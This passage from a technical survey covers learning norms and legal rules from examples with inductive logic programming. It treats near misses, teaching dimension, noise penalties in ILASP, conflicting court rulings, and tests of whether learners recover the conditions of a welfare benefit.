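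What counts as a single respect also depends on the vocabulary. Rabold and colleagues use near misses to explain rules that a program has already learned, such as the rule that a grandfather is a male parent of a parent. Replacing "male" with "female" gives a near miss, a grandmother. Getting a grandson means reversing both parent relations together, so their algorithm lets the user decide which changes count as minimal. They also warn that plain negation can be too vague, since something that isn't large could be small or medium. "Not competent" is vague in the same way because it covers both unconscious and confused patients, and a teacher who shows only unconscious patients leaves the cases with confused patients undecided.

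### How few cases are enough?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a set of possible rules as the smallest number of cases with which a teacher can single out the right rule, whichever rule in the set that is. The learner may return any rule that fits the cases, so the cases have to eliminate every rule except the right one.

*Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) gives the number of cases needed to teach a single rule built from yes-or-no properties as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of conditions in the rule and n is the number of properties on record. The robot's rule has three conditions and the records have three properties, so the teacher needs four cases. If the records also included three irrelevant properties, such as whether the patient is over 80, the teacher would need five. The extra case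 would be a second patient who requires notification and differs from Ben in all three irrelevant properties.

With six properties, a teacher needs at most seven cases to teach any such rule exactly. Cakmak and Thomaz compare this with a standard guarantee for random examples, which requires 96 examples for a 95% chance of learning a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer random examples would often be enough.

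A teacher normally has to know the rule to choose cases this well, but an expert on ethics may be able to judge cases without being able to state a rule. Such an expert can start from one positive case, change each of the six properties in turn and judge the result, which also makes seven cases. If a change reverses the verdict, the changed property is a condition of the rule.

Some rules are hard to teach even when the teacher chooses the cases well. Goldman and Kearns describe a set of rules that, applied to a library of 1,000 books, would each either allow every loan or forbid the loan of just one book. One refused loan is enough to identify a banned book, but the teacher needs all 1,000 cases to show that no book is banned. A learner that prefers short rules would assume that there is no ban unless shown one, so the teacher has to supply every exception that matters.

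Ordinary people don't naturally choose the best cases, but they choose significantly better ones when researchers give them a strategy or a general rule of thumb. Cakmak and Thomaz's paper summarizes experiments showing this on three teaching problems.

### Letting the program ask

In active learning, the program chooses the cases and a person labels them. Shapiro's early work on inducing Prolog programs relied on questions to the user. For a rule over six properties, Cakmak and Thomaz put the number of questions needed between 10 and 64. The upper end is high because a rule with six conditions is satisfied by only one of the 64 possible combinations, and the program may have to try nearly all of them to find it. Once it has a positive case, six more questions are enough. It therefore makes sense for the expert to supply a case like Ben's and for the program to ask about the near misses.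 Cakmak and Thomaz also propose that teacher and learner share the choice of examples.

GenEth lets the ethicist choose the cases, but its help system suggests what type of case might refine the principle. Anderson and Anderson don't explain how it generates these suggestions. The system could look for pairs of actions where the principle ranks each above the other, since a preference for either action would force the principle to change.

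A learner that has found several rival rules can select the question that best separates them. *Handling Change in Normative Specifications* (Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for doing this with revisions of an institution's rules, adapted from a technique for generating tests that Sheila McIlraith published in 1994. The program searches for relevant literals, which are facts that the use case leaves open and that would eliminate some but not all of the rival revisions. For each fact, it counts how many revisions a "yes" would eliminate and how many a "no" would. The smaller number is the fact's score, because the designer's answer will eliminate at least that many revisions. The program then prompts the designer about the fact with the highest score.

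The care robot example illustrates the scoring. Four rules fit the verdicts on Ben and Ruth: the harm rule, the competence rule, the emergency rule (refusal and serious harm) and the rule with all three conditions.

| Patient | Harm | Competence | Emergency | All three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, refuses, serious harm | notify | do not | notify | do not | 2 |
| Not competent, takes the medicine, serious harm | notify | notify | do not | do not | 2 |
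| Not competent, refuses, little harm | do not | notify | do not | do not | 1 |

The first two questions identify one of the four rules whatever the nurse answers. Under the hospital's policy, both answers are "do not notify", which leaves the rule with all three conditions. But the method compares only the rules on its list. An unlisted rule that requires refusal and a lack of competence, whatever the level of harm, also fits both answers. The third question is needed to eliminate it.

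### Four rival repairs

Athakravi and colleagues tested their method on the file-sharing institution, using four similar repairs of the rule about what counts as a download:

- Revision 1: an agent downloads a block when it takes the block from an agent that has it.
- Revision 2: as in revision 1, but when any agent commits a violation, every agent also counts as downloading all of the violator's blocks.
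- Revision 3: an agent downloads a block when it takes the block from another agent, whether or not the supplier has it.
- Revision 4: as in revision 1, but an agent that commits a violation also counts as downloading every block that anyone has.

(The printed version of revision 3 has agents downloading from themselves. This is probably a misprint, because such a rule would miss Alice's violation at time 6.)

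Their program produced these scores for facts about time 6, when Alice takes block x4 from Bob:

| Possible fact | Revisions eliminated if true | Revisions eliminated if false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob commits a violation by downloading x1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Alice commits a violation by downloading x1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bob commits misuse | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the designer answers that Bob committed no such violation, this eliminates revisions 2 and 4. An answer that he did eliminates one of them, but only when combined with the fact that he committed no misuse, so each of these two facts gets half a point. The question about Alice scores 0 because a "yes" eliminates nothing. The program therefore asks about Bob.

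The score of zero for Alice seems too low. She takes only x4 at time 6, so under revisions 1 and 3 she cannot commit a violation by downloading x1, and a "yes" should count against both. The encoding in Athakravi's earlier project would explain the score. It rejects a revision when something the revision predicts does not happen, but not when something happens that the revision doesn't predict. If the program counted both kinds of error, the question about Alice would score 2, the highest possible score with four rivals.

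No question about this trace distinguishes revision 1 from revision 3, because they disagree only when an agent takes a block from a supplier that doesn't have it, which never seems to happen in the trace. The designer could add a time 7, at which Bob tries to take a block from Charlie that Charlie doesn't have. Revision 3 counts this as a download and revision 1 does not, so the designer could then choose between them by saying whether Bob now has the block. Athakravi and colleagues suggest longer traces as future work. A solver could search for a suitable one, much as Li's program searches for traces on which two institutions conflict.

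Finding the questions can take a lot of computation. In Athakravi's project, the first attempt produced more than 30,000 answer sets with only two rival revisions. Restricting the search to facts that the changed rules could produce reduced the number to 1,152. Athakravi also doubted whether ranking the questions was worth the effort, since the learner returns few revisions when the problem is well defined. The designer could then just answer any relevant question.

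### Judging every case

In a very small domain, the expert can judge every possible case. The care robot has eight kinds of patient, and MedEthEx has 18 possible cases. The resulting table of judgments is already a complete policy, so ILP only has to turn it into readable rules.

This soon becomes impractical, because each new yes-or-no property doubles the number of cases. GenEth's five driving duties allow 18,225 combinations of differentials. Half of these repeat the other half with the actions swapped, so an ethicist would need to judge more than 9,000, which would take about 150 hours at one a minute. However, a computer can check a finished principle on all the combinations and show the ethicist only the contradictory results.

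### When the cases are artificial

Experts who choose their own cases may pick only clear ones, which leaves the rule's boundary undetermined. The Andersons' reliance on consensus could make this worse, because people agree most readily about clear cases. But people can still agree on a near miss, as the cases of the virus and cancer patients in MedEthEx show.

Programs that generate cases by changing one property at a time can produce cases that could never happen. For example, a car might injure a pedestrian without hitting anything. An expert judging this case may imagine details that make it possible, and label the imagined case instead. Athakravi found a similar problem with questions about facts that no version of the rules could produce, because the answers could eliminate a revision for a misleading reason. Rabold and colleagues avoid invented cases by choosing near misses only from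 the people and objects already in the data, but a hospital's records, for example, may contain no near miss for a rare but important condition.

Language models could turn a list of properties into a realistic story, making it quicker to produce many near misses. None of the norm-learning systems described so far uses this method, so its effect on the learned rules is unknown. The story might also add details outside the vocabulary. If the model makes the competent patient a retired surgeon, the nurse may defer to the patient's medical knowledge, and the learner will attribute the verdict to competence. A designer could have a second model translate each story back into facts and reject the story if those facts don't match the original list. This check would catch a wrong property, but not a detail that the vocabulary has no word for.

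An expert may judge a case differently on paper than on the ward, even if the case is possible and accurately described. Besides the sensitivity to irrelevant details that Hooker and Kim point out, near misses may add another bias, because an expert who sees two descriptions that differ in one word may assume that the word is supposed to matter. To check for this, the designer could show the expert each case separately and mix in real past cases. If the expert's verdicts on the real cases often differ from what the staff decided at the time, the designer should find out why before training on the invented ones.

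## What happens when judgments conflict or are mistaken?

Suppose the care robot's records contain two patients, Maya and Hugo. Both have refused their medicine, face serious harm without it and are not competent to decide. According to the verdicts, the robot must notify the doctor about Maya but not about Hugo. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Hugo falls under an exception that nobody has stated. His record shows that he signed a refusal of this treatment while he was still competent.
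- The records lack a relevant feature. Hugo did sign such a refusal, but the robot's vocabulary has no predicate for it.
- One of the verdicts is a mistake. The nurse may have confused Hugo with another patient.
- People disagree. Two nurses judged the two patients, and they have different views on when to override a refusal.

The facts alone don't settle which explanation is right. If a signed refusal ought to bind the hospital, Hugo's verdict reveals an exception. If it ought not to, the same verdict is a mistake, even if the nurse read the file correctly. Somebody with authority over the policy should make that decision, but the learner's settings often make it first:

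| Setting | What happens to Hugo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Every verdict must fit, and the templates include signed refusals | The learner adds an exception |
| Every verdict must fit, and the templates don't include them | The learner reports that there is no solution |
| Each unexplained verdict costs a penalty | The learner may ignore the verdict |
| Each nurse's verdicts form a separate task | The learner returns two policies |

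GenEth belongs in the second row, except that it asks the ethicist for a new feature or a finer scale instead of giving up.

### Turning past cases into exceptions

Courts often discover exceptions one case at a time. *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP* (Athakravi, Satoh and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that turns a list of past cases into a general rule with exceptions. Each case is a set of factors with one of two outcomes. A default outcome applies when no factors are present.

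Their example concerns whether a seller has deprived a buyer of what the buyer was entitled to:

| Case | Factors | Deprived? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | none | no |
| 1 | delivered on time | no |
| 2 | delivered on time, damaged | yes |
| 3 | delivered on time, damaged, repairable, buyer set a deadline for the repair, repaired in time | no |

One case can attack another if it has the opposite outcome and all of the other's factors plus at least one more. Case 2 can therefore attack the default, and Case 3 can attack Case 2. The program starts from the default and keeps only the necessary attacks. If two cases could overturn the same outcome and one contains all the factors of the other, only the case with fewer factors attacks. Case 2 could also attack Case 1, but the program drops that attack because Case 1 only repeats the default outcome.

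The factors that the attacking case adds become the exception. With longer names for the predicates, the result is:

```
not_deprived :- not exception1.
exception1 :- on_time, damaged, not exception2.
exception2 :- repairable, repair_deadline, repaired_in_time.
```

The buyer is not deprived unless the goods arrived on time but damaged. Even then, the buyer is not deprived if the seller repaired them in time. A later case could attack Case 3 and add a third level, so a chain of attacks becomes a set of nested exceptions.

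Suppose the seller misses the repair deadline. This case shares four of Case 3's five factors, but `exception2` requires the repair to be on time, so it doesn't apply. The outcome is therefore the same as in Case 2, and the buyer was deprived. Athakravi and colleagues show that the learned program always agrees with the definitions of attack, and it gives a definite verdict on every combination of factors.

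An exception contains every factor that the attacking case adds. A learner that minimizes rule length would keep only one of the three conditions in `exception2`, and if that condition were `repairable`, the rule would excuse a seller who never repaired anything. But keeping every factor can also produce odd results. The first exception requires delivery on time, so if the goods arrive both late and damaged, the program concludes that the buyer was not deprived. A past case of late, damaged goods with the opposite outcome would correct this.

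The method requires cases with identical factors to have identical outcomes. If two courts decide the same facts differently, neither case has more factors than the other, so neither can be an exception to the other. Athakravi and colleagues left such inconsistencies to future work.

A related method, abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, treats past cases as arguments and determines which survive attacks by other cases. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) gives an example in which contradictory cases make this method reject the default outcome, although no surviving case attacks it. The paper presents a version that always tolerates such contradictions. In *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), contradictory cases attack each other. Many researchers still start from consistent cases,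 as in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025).

### The cost of leaving a verdict unexplained

ILASP can allow for mistaken verdicts by attaching a penalty to each example. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) defines a hypothesis's score as its length plus the penalties of the examples it leaves unexplained. ILASP returns the hypothesis with the lowest score, which must explain every example with an infinite penalty.

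Suppose the hospital's policy is already in the background knowledge, and the learner only has to find out who is exempt:

```
notify(P) :- patient(P), high_harm(P), not exempt(P).
```

The examples are four patients who face serious harm. One refused orally without a witness, one in writing without a witness, and one orally with a witness. The nurse wants the doctor notified about all three. Hugo refused in writing with a witness, and the nurse does not want the doctor notified. This rule fits all four verdicts:

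```
exempt(P) :- patient(P), written(P), witnessed(P).
```

Its length is 3, leaving out the type condition. Here are the scores of the main candidates when every verdict has a penalty of 4 or of 2:

| Who is exempt | Length | Wrong verdicts | Score at penalty 4 | Score at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1 | 4 | **2** |
| Anyone who refused in writing | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Anyone who refused before a witness | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
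| Anyone who did both | 3 | 0 | **3** | 3 |

At penalty 4, ILASP learns the exception. At penalty 2, it treats the verdict on Hugo as noise, and the robot will notify the doctor against his written wishes. The calculation would be the same if the nurse had made a mistake about Hugo, so at penalty 4 ILASP would learn a general exception from a single mistake.

Each repeated example carries its own penalty. If a second patient like Hugo got the same verdict, leaving out the exception would add 4 to the score even at the lower penalty, so ILASP would learn it. ILASP is therefore more likely to learn exceptions that come up often. It will learn a protection that matters once a year only if the example showing it has a high penalty, so somebody has to recognise the protection's importance in advance.

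Law and colleagues used ILASP to learn from the CAVIAR videos when people start and stop meeting. The group of people meeting changed in only 22 of 24,530 examples, so they gave each of those 22 a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 1, they expected ILASP to treat the changes as noise and learn no rules.

Some other systems accept any hypothesis that leaves at most a set number of examples unexplained. This makes the search easier, but the user has to guess how many verdicts are wrong. If the guess is too low, the learner may find no solution or fit the mistakes, and if it is too high, the learner may ignore correct verdicts.

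The record of a case may also be wrong even though the verdict is right. Cropper and Dumančić distinguish mislabelled examples from errors in the background knowledge and from background knowledge that doesn't suit the task, for instance because it lacks a relevant concept. A penalty doesn't distinguish between these problems. Law and colleagues learned people's sushi preferences from rankings that were consistent for each person, but still treated the data as noisy because the descriptions might omit something that mattered to the person. That is reasonable for predicting what people will order. With norms, an unexplained verdict may be the only sign that the vocabulary lacks a concept, so an expert should review the examples that the learner left out.

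### How many mistakes can learners tolerate?

In 2017, *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* argued that standard ILP cannot find the intended program if even one label is wrong. The paper introduced ∂ILP, which gradually adjusts the weights of possible rules, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. With 10% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP still found a perfect answer on five of six tasks.

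Law and colleagues disputed the claim about ILP. They ran ILASP3 on five of the six tasks, and with up to 40% of the labels wrong, its results were mostly similar to ∂ILP's. When most labels were wrong, ILASP3 often learned the opposite concept, such as "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than". They argue that a learner should do this, since it has only the labels to go by. The same would happen with norms if most of the judges were wrong, and a low number of unexplained verdicts would not reveal the problem.

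*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) tests a different approach, using a pretrained model called NRI that proposes rules for a new task without further training. The table compares NRI with RIPPER, an older rule learner, and with decision trees. The table also includes two experiments by Law and colleagues. In one, ILASP3 learned to recognise networks with a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. In the other, it learned which journeys a traveller would prefer.

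| Learner | Task | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | Routes through networks | 20% | well over 90% |
| ILASP3 | Journey preferences | 20% | over 90% |
| ILASP3 | Journey preferences | 40% | just under 80% |
| NRI | Rule induction | 0%, then 30% | 92.3%, then 87.4% |
| RIPPER | Same as NRI | 0%, then 30% | 98.4%, then 70.3% |
| Decision trees | Same as NRI | 0%, then 30% | 100%, then 69.9% |

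NRI was less accurate than the other two methods on clean data but overtook them when about 15% of the labels were wrong. The ILASP3 results come from different tasks, so they don't show whether NRI or ILASP3 handles errors better.

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, let the user state in advance how often the labels are likely to be wrong. They added noise to between 10% and 50% of the training examples and found no significant difference between their method and a simpler score that adds the number of errors to the program's length. They attribute this to their overly optimistic setting, which assumed about one error in 5,000 examples.

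In all these experiments, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. Random mistakes tend not to follow a pattern, so no short rule explains them. People's mistakes about norms may be more regular. If nurses often assume that patients over 80 are not competent, a condition about age will explain many of their wrong verdicts, and a noise-tolerant learner may add it to the policy. High accuracy with random errors is therefore weak evidence that a learner would remain accurate when the errors come from prejudice.

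Mistakes can also occur in the records of events from which obligations are learned. The verdict may be right even though a sensor or a clerk missed an event. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) used ILASP to learn reward machines from such records. A reward machine tracks which steps of a task an agent has completed, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. The agent always received correct information about whether it had succeeded, but its sensors were sometimes wrong about what had happened on the way.

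In the main tests, only the sensors for the first step were unreliable. The agents solved both coffee tasks even when a detection was right only 80% of the time. On the hardest grid task, visiting four places in order, they succeeded reliably at 90% accuracy but did worse at 80%. An earlier ILP method that assumed perfect sensors did well on all three tasks without noise but much worse with it.

At 80% reliability, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right in about a third of the records. A norm with many steps, such as a complaints procedure with several deadlines, could present the same difficulty.

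Parac and colleagues also show how a learner can treat a second valid option as noise. In their example, an agent may complete a task by going to either A or B. The penalties for all the examples add up to 10, and adding another route to the machine carries a penalty of 6. If the agent goes to each place equally often, ignoring one carries a penalty of only 5, so ILASP learns a machine that accepts only A or only B. As the proportions change, it can switch back and forth between the two. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, because the number of new records needed for a switch grows exponentially in the long run and trained agents tend to keep to a few routes, which stabilises the proportions. But a hospital that lets staff either phone or message the doctor could still end up with a rule that accepts only phone calls. Collecting more records in the same proportions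 would not help, because the total penalty for the examples is fixed.

### Is neck pain an illness?

Some conflicts remain after everyone has checked the facts. In 2008, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, classified neck pain as an illness. In 2022, a court in Bari held that it is merely pain. The crime of personal injury requires an illness, so someone who caused another person only neck pain would be guilty under the first ruling but not under the second.

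Dovier and colleagues came across these rulings while encoding the Italian Criminal Code. They had planned to resolve such conflicts with three traditional maxims, under which a specific rule prevails over a general one, a higher authority over a lower one, and a later decision over an earlier one. Here, the second maxim favours the Court of Cassation and the third favours Bari. They did not choose between them. Instead, their program reports the clash:

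```
contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) :- only_pain(I), illness(I).
```

If the injury is neck pain, both classifications hold and so does `contradiction`, which shows the user that the courts disagree. `contradiction` also holds when a judgment conflicts with the code itself. In one case, the violence had injured the victim, so the articles implied robbery, but the court had convicted the defendant of snatch theft.

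Lawyers commonly hold that a later rule of lower rank cannot override an earlier one of higher rank. This principle would favour the Court of Cassation, but it was developed for legislation, whereas past judgments in Italy only guide later courts. Reporting the contradiction leaves the decision to a judge, which suits a tool that advises courts.

A learner that uses penalties would hide the conflict. Suppose it has to learn `illness` from the two rulings, each with the same penalty. Every hypothesis gets one of them wrong, so the learner picks the shortest. The rule `illness(I) :- neck_pain(I)` has length 2 and having no rule has length 0, so the result agrees with the Bari ruling. If the learner had to learn `not_illness` instead, the result would agree with the Court of Cassation. The designer could give a larger penalty to the higher court's ruling or the later one, but that would mean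 choosing a maxim.

### Majorities, separate policies and probabilities

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to take a vote on each case and learn from the majority verdicts. The result can be a policy that nobody holds. Suppose one nurse would notify the doctor whenever the harm is serious, another whenever the patient is not competent, and a third whenever the patient has refused. Each policy is one rule of length 2. The majority favours notifying the doctor when at least two of the three conditions hold, which takes three rules with a total length of 9:

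```
notify(P) :- patient(P), high_harm(P), not competent(P).
notify(P) :- patient(P), high_harm(P), refused(P).
notify(P) :- patient(P), refused(P), not competent(P).
```

The outcome is worse if the learner has a majority verdict on each of the eight kinds of patient, with a penalty of 2 for each verdict it gets wrong. Lower scores are better, and each nurse's policy scores 6 with two verdicts wrong, while the policy that gets all eight right scores 9. The learner therefore returns one nurse's policy, but the score doesn't determine which, because the nurses' policies tie.

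Voting also hides how much people disagreed. In the Andersons' test of GenEth, 17 answers differed from the program's. Seven of them came from one ethicist, who may have been following a different principle. A data set of majority verdicts would have omitted all 17.

Learning separate rules for each person or group would reveal such a difference. Law and colleagues did this with the preferences of 60 people, who had each compared every pair among ten cars. ILASP3 learned a ranked list of weak constraints for each person. One person's list put a hybrid engine first, then an automatic saloon car, then a small engine. The learned preferences predicted 88% of withheld comparisons. Some of these followed from comparisons in the training data, so Law and colleagues also withheld every comparison involving one car, and accuracy was still 86%.

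Some people had also contradicted themselves, for example by preferring one car to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Penalties are therefore still needed even with separate rule sets. Car preferences are also matters of taste, and people can buy different cars. But a ward with one robot needs one decision about each patient, so the hospital would still have to choose between the nurses' policies whenever they differed. Each policy would also be based on fewer verdicts.

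Probabilistic rules keep a single policy but record how well it fits. Sharma and colleagues learn an ordinary set of rules and then attach two probabilities to its predictions. If `predicted` stands for the learned policy, the result might be:

```
0.8 :: notify(P) :- predicted(P).
0.1 :: notify(P) :- not predicted(P).
```

The label has an 80% chance of being "notify" when the policy's decision is to notify the doctor, and a 10% chance when the decision is not to. The format requires the policy's decision to match the label more often than not in both cases, so the probabilities never change the decision.

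A single probability for the whole policy can also obscure which cases people disagree about. Suppose ten nurses judge two kinds of patient, and the policy is to notify the doctor about both. All ten would notify the doctor about the first kind, but only six would about the second. Since 16 of the 20 verdicts match the policy, both kinds get a probability of about 0.8. The Andersons' idea of a separate probability for each disjunct would distinguish the two kinds if different disjuncts covered them.

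A probability of 0.6 for the disputed patients could arise because four of the ten nurses reject the policy, or because all ten accept it but find these cases hard to judge. The hospital could find out which by asking the same nurses about similar patients a few weeks later. If the same four object again, they probably disagree with the policy, but if different nurses object each time, mistakes are the more likely explanation.

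## Do rule learners find the reasons behind decisions?

A learned policy can decide almost every case correctly and still lack one of the real policy's conditions. We can only check for this if we know the rationale, meaning the conditions that actually determined the decisions, and with real decisions we often don't. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, therefore invented a welfare benefit with known conditions and tested whether a program could recover them from decided cases.

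### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies if all of these conditions hold:

1. The applicant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
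5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features of an application matter: age, sex, the five contribution years, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, distance and the type of patient. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features to see whether they would mislead the learner.

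For the fail-many data, a program generated 2,400 applicants, half of them eligible. For each condition, it made 200 ineligible applicants who failed that condition and chose their other details at random, so most of them failed several conditions. Bench-Capon also made fail-one data, in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition.

Suppose a set of rules ignores the contributions condition but is otherwise perfect. On the fail-one data, it wrongly accepts the 200 applicants who fail only that condition, so it scores 91.7%. On the fail-many data, those 200 applicants may also fail any of the other five conditions. If the chance of failing each one is a half, only one applicant in 32 meets all five. The rules therefore wrongly accept about six people and score 99.7%. The same calculation gives the scores for ignoring more conditions:

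| Conditions ignored | Score on fail-many data | Score on fail-one data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |

### What neural networks learned

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, which don't produce readable rules, on fail-many data. The networks scored between 98.75% and 99.25% on new fail-many applicants but only 72% to 77% on fail-one applicants, roughly what a program that ignored three conditions would score.

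Bench-Capon tested what the networks had learned about age by giving them applicants who met the other five conditions and varying only their age and sex. Two networks granted the benefit at almost any age. The third took some account of age and sex, though very inaccurately, and had the lowest overall score of the three. A similar check showed that none had learned the distance condition.

Training on fail-one data gave better results. One network never learned to fit the training cases, but the other two scored about 98% on new fail-one applicants. In these two networks, women began to qualify at 45 and men at 50. Both ages are 15 years too low, but the gap between them is correct. The same networks scored 99.25% and 99.00% on fail-many applicants, almost the same as before, so that score did not reflect the improvement in the rationale.

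Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern neural networks and turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. They first confirm that a program is accurate overall. An expert then designs a separate test for each condition of interest. Every case in a test meets all the other conditions, so a program can do well only if it has learned the condition being tested.

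The table gives their approximate results. A program that granted every application would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test.

| Training data | Fail-many test | Fail-one test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 fail-many cases | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 2,400 fail-one cases | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 fail-many cases | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
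| 50,000 fail-one cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

The networks learned the age and distance conditions better from 2,400 fail-one cases than from 50,000 fail-many cases. They could represent both conditions, since they scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests in a simplified benefit that depended only on age and distance, even after training on fail-many data. With six conditions, the applicants who failed on age or distance had usually failed another condition too, so the networks could reject most of them without learning the age or distance condition.

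### What rule learners recovered

Several researchers have applied methods that produce readable rules to the same benefit. In *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain*, Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng looked for association rules, which record that certain features tend to occur together. They made the task easier by removing the irrelevant features and using their knowledge of the benefit to sort ages into under 60, 60 to 64 and over 64. Steging, Renooij and colleagues report in their survey, *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, that the method still succeeded only partly and had trouble with the distance condition.

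Johnston and Governatori, in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, presented a learner called HeRO in 2003. It produces rules in defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule overrides a weaker one. HeRO starts with no rules. At each step it adds the rule that most increases the number of correctly decided cases, and it stops when no rule would help. For the welfare benefit it learned this list, in which later rules are stronger:

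```
1: grant
2: refuse if the patient is an in-patient and the distance is short
3: refuse if the applicant is not the spouse
4: refuse if the applicant is absent
5: refuse if the applicant is under 60
6: refuse if the applicant has more than 3000 in capital
```

These rules were 99.8% accurate, but HeRO scored only 82% on data that tested each condition in isolation. The rules omit the contributions condition, let men qualify at 60 and include only half of the distance condition. That half is also reversed, since the benefit is meant for people whose spouse is an in-patient nearby. The labels for in-patients and out-patients were probably swapped somewhere. Johnston and Governatori say the rules correspond closely to the original conditions and would be easy for a law worker to understand. They are easy to understand, but a law worker who didn't already know about the contributions condition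 would have no reason to suspect it was missing.

HeRO's rules grant the benefit by default and refuse it under certain conditions. Johnston and Governatori also produced a version that refuses by default and grants the benefit if the applicant is a spouse, is not absent, is at least 60 and has no more than 3,000 in capital, though the distance rule can still override this. The two versions had the same accuracy but, as usual with defaults, can give different results when a fact is missing.

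### Learning from an expert's reasons

Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, let an expert explain some of the decisions. They illustrate the idea with three people who apply for credit:

| Applicant | Pays regularly? | Rich? | Hair | Credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Brown | no | yes | blonde | yes |
| Mr Grey | no | no | grey | no |
| Miss White | yes | no | blonde | yes |

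The rule "Give credit to blondes" fits all three decisions. But if an expert says that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich, the learner must explain her case with a rule that has "rich" among its conditions, so the rule about hair is no longer enough.

Možina and colleagues added this requirement to CN2, an established rule learner that uses covering. They first ran ordinary CN2 on 70% of the 2,400 fail-many cases and kept the rest for testing. It learned six rules and scored 99%. Five were sensible, but the sixth refused the benefit to everyone over 89.

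Next, they repeatedly trained the program on part of the training data to find the case it most often got wrong, and an expert explained the correct decision. For example, the expert explained that one applicant was refused because they had missed contributions in years 1, 4 and 5. After six such explanations, the program had 11 rules, and the rule about people over 89 was gone. (Možina and colleagues report seven explanations, but the rounds they describe add up to six.) The new rules got one of the 720 test cases wrong.

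| Condition | HeRO | CN2 alone | CN2 with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 for everyone | 60 for everyone | 60 for everyone |
| Contributions | missing | one of the ten pairs of missed years | two of the ten pairs, and three sets of three years |
| Spouse | found | found | found |
| Absence | found | found | found |
| Capital | found | found, with a limit of 2,900 | found, with a limit of 2,900 |
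| Distance | half found | missing | found, with a limit of 735 instead of 750 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99% | 99.8% |

HeRO and the explained version of CN2 were equally accurate, but the explained version recovered much more of the rationale. HeRO's limits on ages and amounts also came partly from Johnston and Governatori, who used their knowledge of the benefit to divide both into ranges before training.

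The contributions condition is still far from complete in the explained version. An applicant who missed exactly two years should not get the benefit, but the rules cover only two of the ten possible pairs of missed years. The only wrong answer in the test was for an 84-year-old man who had missed years 1 and 3.

None of the rule learners found the higher pension age for men. Možina and colleagues point out that the learners didn't need it to fit the training data, because every man in the relevant age range who was refused had also failed another condition.

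A dedicated test could also miss this mistake. The age test in Steging and colleagues' experiment uses ages in five-year steps, which gives 40 combinations of age and sex. A rule that set the pension age at 60 for everyone would be wrong about only one of them, men aged 60, and would score 97.5%. A separate test for men aged 60 to 64 would reveal the error, but its designer would have to know that sex might matter.

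The explanations helped because the expert already knew the conditions and named the relevant ones correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a few good reasons can repair a set of rules, but not that a program can find all the conditions on its own. The program contributed by picking out the cases worth explaining, which is useful in an office that has decided thousands of claims and recorded a short reason for each.

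Možina and colleagues also tested the method with wrong labels, by replacing some of the labels with random ones. About half of the random labels were right, so a noise rate of 40% means that about 20% of the labels were wrong. At a noise rate of 20%, CN2 scored 88.7% and the version with explanations scored 92.0%. At 40%, the scores were 83.3% and 85.0%. Možina and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20% may be a low estimate of the share of wrongly decided cases in routine legal decision-making, and a British parliamentary report that put the error rate for one disability benefit at 50%. The explanations made CN2 more robust, but at realistic error rates the advantage was under two percentage points.

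### Would ILP find the contributions condition?

With the fixed features that HeRO and CN2 use, the contributions condition takes ten rules, one for each pair of years. As with the poker hands, ILP can avoid the repetition by using variables:

```
refused(P) :- missed(P, Y1), missed(P, Y2), Y1 != Y2.
```

This can decide whether a noise-tolerant learner keeps the condition. In the fail-many data, about six applicants fail only on contributions. Suppose the learner minimizes a score that adds the length of its rules to the number of cases they leave unexplained. The rule above has length 4 and explains all six cases, so including it lowers the score. Each of the ten separate rules has length 3 and explains only about two of the cases, so the learner gets a lower score by leaving them all out.

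Steging, Renooij and colleagues have published both kinds of benefit data for other researchers to use, and they suggest ILP as one method to try.

### A real law with 1,024 possible cases

Steging and colleagues' other test uses two articles of the Dutch civil code, which determine when a person must repair damage they have caused. As a logic program, their version of the law looks like this:

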